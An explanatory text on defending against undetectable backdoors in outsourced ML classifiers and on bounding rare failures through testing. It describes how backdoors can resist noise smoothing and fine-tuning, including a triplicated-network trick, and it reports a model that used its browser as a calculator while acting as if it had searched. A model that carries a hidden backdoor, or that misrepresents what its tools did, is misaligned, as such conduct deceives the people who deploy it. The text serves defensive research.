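A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier has a backdoor can always remove any backdoor by deleting the classifier and training a new one. In practice, the bank needs a method that costs much less than retraining and keeps the accuracy it paid Snoogle for. The undetectability theorems don't settle whether such a method exists, because a model can be repaired without first determining whether it has a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use Or Zamir's comparison to handwashing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

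### Averaging over noisy copies

The 2022 paper that proved backdoors can be undetectable also contains a way to neutralise some of them. For each application x, the bank makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier h on all of them and averages the scores:

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t),

where each entry of t comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, the noisy copies of x and of its triggered version x′ cover almost the same region, so the two averages are close. For scores between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

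|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

where e√2 is about 3.84. If a trigger moves the application by a distance of 1 and σ is 20, the averaged score moves by at most 0.19. This holds for every h, however maliciously someone built it. About 1,000 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with almost 99 per cent probability.

Smoothing reduces accuracy. If the inputs are spread evenly over some region, it adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of entries in the input and L is the most that the correct score can change per unit of distance. The √d appears because the noise changes every entry.

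This bound is too weak to be much use for pictures. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, the client accepts an extra error of 0.1, and a trigger may move the score by at most 0.25. Even if the correct score changed as slowly as it could while still ranging from −1 to 1, the two bounds together would cover only triggers up to length 0.4. Changing one pixel by one level already makes a trigger of length 1. The client can still smooth the model and measure its accuracy afterward. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier experiments suggesting that several ordinary networks stay accurate when smoothed.

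The client needs to measure it because a smoothed model can also satisfy the robustness bound by becoming useless. The key of the Fourier backdoor reverses the answer on nearly every input, including the noisy copies, so it reverses the average too. With a key of length 20 and a σ of 200, the theorem limits the difference between the averages with and without the key to at most 0.38. Since one is roughly the negative of the other, both must lie within about 0.19 of zero. The key can't move the score far because the smoothed classifier no longer gives a clear answer to any input.

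A constructor who knows σ can also design the backdoor to withstand the noise. Noise would spoil an ordinary signature by flipping some of its bits, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the constructor can store the signature in an error-correcting code, which the model can still decode. This requires a larger trigger, which is a drawback only if somebody would notice it. In the extreme case, the client would need so much noise to disable the backdoor that the classifier would fail on honest applications.

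Smoothing also doesn't help against an attack that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe, in which Snoogle makes the model give the wrong answer on every input close to a chosen customer's. All the noisy copies of that customer's input then get the wrong answer. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes because the affected region is so small.

### A network that further training cannot change

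Another remedy is to train the delivered model a little more on clean data to try to disrupt the backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that this can fail, because any neural network can be rewritten so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it, whatever objective the client uses.

The construction puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight can alter the output of at most one copy, and the majority stays the same because the other two still agree. The gradient is therefore zero. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it leaves them unchanged. The new network is about three times as large as the original and has one extra layer.

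This rules out further training as a general way to remove backdoors, but the trick is easy to notice. Anyone who reads the weights will see three identical copies, and a client whose fine-tuning changes nothing has good reason to suspect a problem.

The signature backdoor often resists further training without this trick. As long as the client's data contain no valid signature, the verification circuit outputs a negative number, which a final ReLU turns into zero. Small changes to the circuit's weights then have no effect on the network's output, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far the Fourier and ReLU backdoors can be made to resist further training without the trick.

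### Correcting answers without looking for errors

*Oblivious Defense* builds on program self-correction, an idea from the 1980s for getting correct answers from a faulty program without looking for its errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, we pick a random number, say 20, and have the program compute 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. Then we have it add the results, 57 and 25. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45 per cent, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result nearly always gives 82.

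Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a mitigator as an efficient algorithm that can query the suspect model and draw correctly labelled examples. Its output must be accurate and practically the same as a clean reference's. The reference must depend only on the true distribution of inputs and labels, and be fixed before Snoogle chooses a model. Many models would pass the bank's accuracy check, and Snoogle can plant a backdoor by choosing maliciously among them. If the mitigator's output is essentially the same whichever of these models it is given, Snoogle's choice no longer matters.

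The mitigator works only if the delivered model is accurate and the correct function belongs to a known, well-behaved family. The bank can check accuracy on a random sample. It has to assume the second condition, but it doesn't have to trust Snoogle.

### A credit score recovered from two other customers

Suppose the correct credit score is 3a + 2b + 1, where a and b are numbers between 0 and 10. The bank knows that the score is linear but not what the formula is. Snoogle's model is right almost everywhere, but for a favoured customer with a = 2 and b = 3, and for anyone very similar, it gives 40 instead of 13. The bank can recover the correct score as follows:

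1. Pick a random point in the square of possible customers, say (6, 5). The model gives 29.
2. Pick a second random point on the straight line from the customer through the first point, say (8, 6). The model gives 37.
3. The second point is 1.5 times as far from the customer as the first. The score rises by 8 over that extra half, so it would rise by 16 over the full distance from the customer to the first point. The customer's own score is therefore 29 − 16 = 13.

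The bank repeats this with new random lines and takes the median. It never asks the model about the customer.

In two dimensions, the bank should set the second point's distance from the customer to the distance to the edge of the square along the line, times the square root of a random number between 0 and 1. With n input numbers, it should use the nth root. Each point, taken on its own, is then equally likely to be anywhere in the square. Picking the second point evenly along the line would put it too often near the customer, where Snoogle may have tampered. If Snoogle's model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, a line has at most a 2 per cent chance of using a wrong answer, whichever customer the bank is checking. Smoothing lacks this protection because all its queries are close to the input.

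Small errors grow, however. If the model's two answers can each be off by 0.1, the result in step 3 can be off by 0.5. This error grows with more input numbers, because both random points are then usually far from the customer and at nearly the same distance. For the result to be within δ of the correct score, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input numbers. With 100 input numbers and a tolerance of 10 points, the model must be accurate to within 0.005 points. At that accuracy, and with 1 per cent of the answers arbitrarily wrong, nearly nine lines in ten give a result within the tolerance, and the median of 100 lines almost certainly does.

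In return, the bank needs no labelled examples to make the correction, while learning a linear score from scratch takes more examples as n grows. The number of queries to the model doesn't depend on n.

Within the 10 points, Snoogle can still push the score up or down. An improved version by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues stops Snoogle from pushing the average in either direction and makes errors grow somewhat more slowly than n. This version needs some labelled examples and assumes that any noise in the correct labels is harmless.

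The same method works for polynomials of degree k, with k + 1 points on each line instead of two. The errors then grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ. For a cubic function of 100 numbers, the factor is more than 700 million, even without the constants.

### Rebuilding a whole classifier

For some yes-or-no rules, the bank can replace the entire model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Write each yes as +1 and each no as −1, and suppose the correct rule approves a loan if at least two of three particular answers are yes. As a formula, the rule is

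½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

Every rule about yes-or-no answers can be written as a sum of products like these, each multiplied by a coefficient. The method works if every nonzero coefficient in the correct rule has an absolute value of at least some threshold τ, which is ½ here.

Suppose Snoogle's model is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs (0.17 per cent here). Its coefficients can then differ from the correct ones by at most τ/3, so its large coefficients must belong to the same four products. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find these products by querying the model, even if the application form has thousands of other questions. The bank then throws the model away and estimates the four coefficients from its own labelled records.

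The bank takes only the list of products from Snoogle, and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list. This process would remove a signature backdoor without the bank ever learning whether there had been one.

Mitigation can take much less time than training. For decision trees that use at most log₂ n of n possible questions for each applicant, the mitigator runs in polynomial time. A standard learning method takes about n^(log n) time, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such trees from random examples.

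### Why a loan classifier would probably not qualify

These results assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range. For the yes-or-no rules, every combination of answers has to be equally likely, which is far from true of real loan applications. The bank also has to know in advance that the correct function is close to linear, to a low-degree polynomial, or to a rule with no small coefficients. Someone who hires an outside company to train a neural network usually does so because they don't know this about the function.

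The accuracy requirement can also be severe. For trees that use at most 7 of 128 questions, the formula allows Snoogle's model fewer than two mistakes per million applications.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If Snoogle is honest and its model is perfect, cleaning the model is the same task as learning the correct function when you can ask for the label of any input. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that if nothing is known about the distribution of inputs, being able to ask for labels barely helps a learner compared with having random examples. A black-box mitigator that worked for every distribution would therefore take no less work than training a new model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that reading the weights might still help, but they don't pursue the idea.

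The method protects customers whom Snoogle picked out in advance, because its guarantee holds for every input. The trigger-flagging game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* covers only random triggers but lets the attacker choose the input distribution, so neither result implies the other.

### Repairing an answer without flagging the input

If the bank corrected the favoured customer's score from 40 to 13, it would also learn that something was wrong with the model on that input. This doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems, because the tester in those theorems has no triggers. But it suggests that for tasks with one right answer per input, a client can also use a good mitigator to detect suspicious inputs, by comparing the corrected answer with the original.

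The comparison is much less informative when many answers are acceptable. Two good summaries of the same document can share almost no sentences, so a difference between the model's summary and a corrected one doesn't necessarily mean that someone tampered with the input.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, construct two generative tasks for which they prove that defence by mitigation is possible and defence by detection is not. They study malicious inputs that arrive while a model is in use, and define both kinds of defence as a three-round exchange between a defender and an attacker, both with limited resources. Because the tasks were built for the proof, it remains open whether the same result holds for summaries or chatbots.

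### What happened when researchers tried to remove backdoors

The recent experiments used image classifiers, which none of the mitigators above cover. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, which hides a sparse signal under noise in a classifier's last layers, reports that the trigger worked on 93.5 to 99.6 per cent of small photographs from a standard dataset, depending on the network. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate by amounts that varied across networks and datasets, and Choudhary and colleagues call it unreliable as the only defence. Eggen and colleagues found that the defences they tried against their own backdoor failed unless those defences ruined the model.

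These failures of particular methods don't show that the backdoors are impossible to remove. Against the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, for example, a client with enough labelled images could discard the last layers and train new ones on top of the rest, which would usually take far less computation than training the whole network. This would delete every weight the attacker had altered, without the client having to detect the alteration. But the client would have to guess which layers to replace, and an attacker who expected this could put the backdoor elsewhere. The new layers might also be sensitive to the old trigger for reasons unrelated to the attacker's changes.

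Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers should put more effort into removing backdoors without identifying them first. Kaneko likewise calls oblivious defence the natural response when a defender can't obtain representative triggers. So far, the proven guarantees cover only the functions in the table.

| Correct function | What the client gets | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
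| A bounded score that changes slowly | Small triggers barely move the score | Noise much larger than the trigger, at a cost in accuracy |
| Close to linear | A corrected score for any single input | Evenly spread inputs; errors grow in proportion to the number of inputs |
| Close to a polynomial of low degree | A corrected score for any single input | Evenly spread inputs; errors grow much faster |
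| Close to a yes-or-no rule without small coefficients | A complete clean model | All combinations of answers equally likely; a very accurate model; some labelled examples |

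## How much should a passed test change one's confidence?

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their theorems as "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability" for outsourced training. Testing such a model is still useful, though a reader could easily conclude otherwise because no efficient test can exclude every backdoor. A test that misses one kind of backdoor can still catch others, and many problems with models have nothing to do with backdoors. The bank can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a passed test should change its confidence, given what it suspected beforehand.

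### Ten thousand imaginary classifiers

The numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, the bank thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Snoogle's classifier is clean, a 9 per cent chance that it has a crude backdoor and a 1 per cent chance that it has an undetectable one. The test passes 95 per cent of clean models and 10 per cent of models with crude backdoors. It also passes 95 per cent of undetectably backdoored models, because a noticeably different rate would help the tester tell them from clean ones.

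Out of 10,000 models in these proportions, 8,550 clean ones pass the test, along with 90 that have crude backdoors and 95 that have undetectable ones. A model that passes therefore has a 97.9 per cent chance of being clean, a 1.0 per cent chance of having a crude backdoor and a 1.1 per cent chance of having an undetectable one. One test has reduced the chance of any backdoor from 10 per cent to about 2.1 per cent.

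But the odds that a model has an undetectable backdoor rather than none are 95 to 8,550, or 1 to 90, the same as before. Even a set of tests that caught every crude backdoor would leave a 1.1 per cent chance of an undetectable one.

In general, a passed test multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two pass rates. With a negligible advantage, the ratio is so close to 1 that the change in the odds has no practical importance. The sparse PCA constructions have a weaker guarantee, so the odds can move a little. For example, an advantage of 0.11 could lower the pass rate of backdoored models to 84 per cent and change the odds from 1:90 to about 1:102.

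Now suppose the bank distrusts Snoogle, perhaps because a former employee has described the profile-cleaning service. The bank raises its estimate of the chance of an undetectable backdoor from 1 to 30 per cent, and lowers its estimate of the chance of a clean model to 61 per cent. The test and its result are the same as before.

| | Clean | Crude backdoor | Undetectable backdoor | Any backdoor |
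|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the test | 95% | 10% | 95% | |
| Snoogle mostly trusted, before the test | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Snoogle mostly trusted, after a pass | 97.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Snoogle distrusted, before the test | 61% | 9% | 30% | 39% |
| Snoogle distrusted, after a pass | 66.3% | 1.0% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

The distrustful bank has learned just as much about crude backdoors, but they were never its main worry. To lower the 33.7 per cent, it needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose an honest Snoogle could supply a proof that it trained the model with jointly chosen random numbers 99 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one could fake that proof 1 per cent of the time. Receiving the proof would change the odds of an undetectable backdoor from 30:61 to about 1:200.

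Reading the weights could also help. Suppose that the test in the table only queries the model, and that 25 of the 30 percentage points are for signature backdoors, whose circuit is visible in the weights. If a white-box test passed only 10 per cent of models with signature backdoors and its other pass rates were the same, a pass would lower the chance of any backdoor from 39 to about 12 per cent. These pass rates are optimistic, given how much the success of real white-box audits has varied.

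A failed test can also be evidence about models the bank hasn't tested. If the bank confirms a crude backdoor in one of Snoogle's classifiers, it has learned that Snoogle is willing to plant them. It should raise its estimate of the chance that Snoogle's other models have backdoors, including ones no test would find.

### Faults that have nothing to do with a key

The theorems don't make faults produced by honest training any harder to find. Suppose the classifier has learned from old records to refuse nearly everyone over 60. The bank can submit pairs of applications that differ only in age and see the problem at once, whether or not the classifier also has a backdoor.

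*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) is mainly about the limits of behavioural tests, but it acknowledges that they detect concrete failures and set empirical bounds within the conditions tested. It warns that every such measurement depends on those conditions.

### Ten thousand applications without a failure

A rare failure happens on a small share of ordinary inputs, while a keyed failure happens when somebody uses a secret key to construct an input that causes it. Testing on random inputs can put an upper limit on the rate of rare failures, but not on what someone with the key can do.

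Suppose the bank counts it as a failure if the classifier approves an applicant with no income. It tests 10,000 independent applications of the kind it receives and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^10,000.

If the failure rate p is 0.03 per cent, the chance of passing every test is about 5 per cent, and for any higher rate it is lower. The bank can therefore give 0.03 per cent as a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. With n tests and no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests.

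Engineers have long used this method for mechanical and electrical equipment. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that developers may already have tuned a system to pass, and that choosing its settings afterwards can make it look more reliable than it is. For example, a classifier with a failure rate of 0.05 per cent has a 0.7 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests. If Snoogle privately tried 20 such versions, each on its own sample, the chance that at least one passed would be about 13 per cent. The bank should therefore choose its test applications after delivery and report every attempt.

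The tests must also be independent. If the 10,000 applications consisted of ten nearly identical copies of each of 1,000 applications, the bound would be about 0.3 per cent.

The probability that the failure rate is below a 95 per cent bound depends on what the bank believed beforehand, so it need not be 95 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a cautious approach, in which engineers state only what they are willing to assume and then calculate with the most pessimistic prior that fits. Suppose the bank is 50 per cent confident that the rate is at most 0.001 per cent. The most pessimistic prior then puts a 50 per cent probability on a rate of exactly 0.001 per cent and the rest on a rate just above 0.03 per cent. After 10,000 independent passes, the bank can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 0.03 per cent.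 If its initial confidence was only 10 per cent, its final confidence is 67 per cent.

### What the bound leaves to the key-holder

The undetectability theorems don't weaken any of this. The bound holds equally for a classifier with the signature backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never trigger the backdoor.

But for someone who buys a signature from Snoogle, the failure rate is 100 per cent, however many random applications the bank has tested. If one applicant in 1,000 began using the service, 0.1 per cent of all applications would carry a trigger, which is more than three times the bound, even though the classifier hadn't changed since the test.

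The harm from a backdoor may also be larger and more concentrated than the harm from ordinary errors. At 100,000 applications a year, a failure rate of 0.03 per cent means about 30 bad approvals, probably spread over the year. Someone with the backdoor key could arrange 1,000 bad approvals in one day and leave the country the next.

More testing lowers the upper bound on how often the model fails, but it brings the bank no closer to finding a failure that only a secret key can trigger. Adversarial examples need no key but may be too rare to appear in a random sample, so the bank has to search for them.

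### When the applicants change

The bound can also fail without an attacker, because deployment inputs often differ from test inputs. Suppose self-employed applicants with irregular income made up 0.1 per cent of the bank's sample, or ten people. The bank then launches a loan for them, and they become 5 per cent of all applicants. Ten passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent in this group. This group alone could therefore add about 1.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate, more than 40 times the original bound.

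If the bank knows how the mix has changed, it can weight each group's test results by that group's share in use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes. This corrects the average, but the bank would still have only ten test cases from the group it now cares about, so it would have to test more cases from that group.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives some evidence of how much such changes matter for chatbots. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, had a newer model write the next answer, and measured how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour occurred. They then compared these rates with the rates after release. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average when they used recent conversations, and 2.44 when they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024.

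The largest error for GPT-5.4 had another cause. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors, including this one, to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. "Deployment-like inputs" must therefore include the tools and software around the model as well as what users type. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results don't show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

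### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A company may test a language model on a few thousand queries and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict failures that never occurred in the test. They build on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), in which Wu and Hilton studied small models on formally specified inputs and estimated the probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling.

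The method relies on the randomness in a language model's answers. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. Jones and colleagues call the probability of the bad answer the query's elicitation probability, p. Even if every answer in a test was harmless, comparing p across queries can show that some were much more likely than others to produce a bad answer.

They convert each p into a score,

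ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high. Extending the line predicts the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which says that the tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. The method assumes one of these, the Gumbel shape.

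Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1 per cent of queries have a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 per cent have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have a p of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

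In the main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings the share was 72 per cent, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it gives developers false confidence.

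The total risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. For example, if each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that nobody adapts their queries to the model. Because it uses only ten scores, the result can depend heavily on which queries were in the test. The deployments in the experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't check this.

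Measuring p for any harmful answer, rather than for one fixed sentence, requires many samples per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually all be harmless at that rate. For even rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing estimators can be biased or collapse to zero. An estimate of zero may therefore mean that the estimator failed.

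None of this would expose a signature backdoor. The method extrapolates from how ordinary queries get gradually closer to a rare failure, but a query with only part of a signature is no closer to triggering the backdoor than a query with none.

### What a safety claim should state

"The classifier passed our safety tests" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. The claim should state who built the model and what the tester assumes about them, what access the tester had, and where the inputs came from. If the bank mostly trusts Snoogle, it could write:

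> We assume that Snoogle did not plant a backdoor. We queried the delivered classifier but did not examine its weights. After delivery, we drew 10,000 applications at random from those we received this spring, and the classifier approved no applicant without income. We are 95 per cent confident that it would approve an applicant without income in fewer than 0.03 per cent of this spring's applications. We have not tested applications designed to deceive it.

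If the bank distrusts Snoogle, it can keep the measurement, because the bound doesn't depend on Snoogle's honesty. But it has to replace the first sentence with "Snoogle may have planted a backdoor that our tests cannot detect" and the last with "Anyone who holds a key may be able to get any application approved".

A claim that gives a precise probability needs the same care about where its inputs came from. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often artificially generated prompts make language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with the method used to generate the prompts, so the paper presents them as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

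OpenAI's deployment study contains a good example of a claim stated with its assumptions. Williams and colleagues predicted that any new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in less than 0.00286 per cent of ChatGPT answers from GPT-5.4. Their audit of about 700,000 sampled answers found no new types. A type that occurred at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and would have a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that the samples were independent, that there were at most ten new types, and that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times.

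OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also lists the traffic it left out, including business accounts and conversations with attached files. The assumption about the audit is the hardest to check. The main evidence for it is that the same kind of audit would have caught the calculator behaviour, which was fairly common, before an earlier model was released. The paper adds that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

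Anyone who warns that a model could contain an undetectable backdoor should likewise state what access the tester has and, if the tester can read the weights, which kind of network and honest training process the proof covers.
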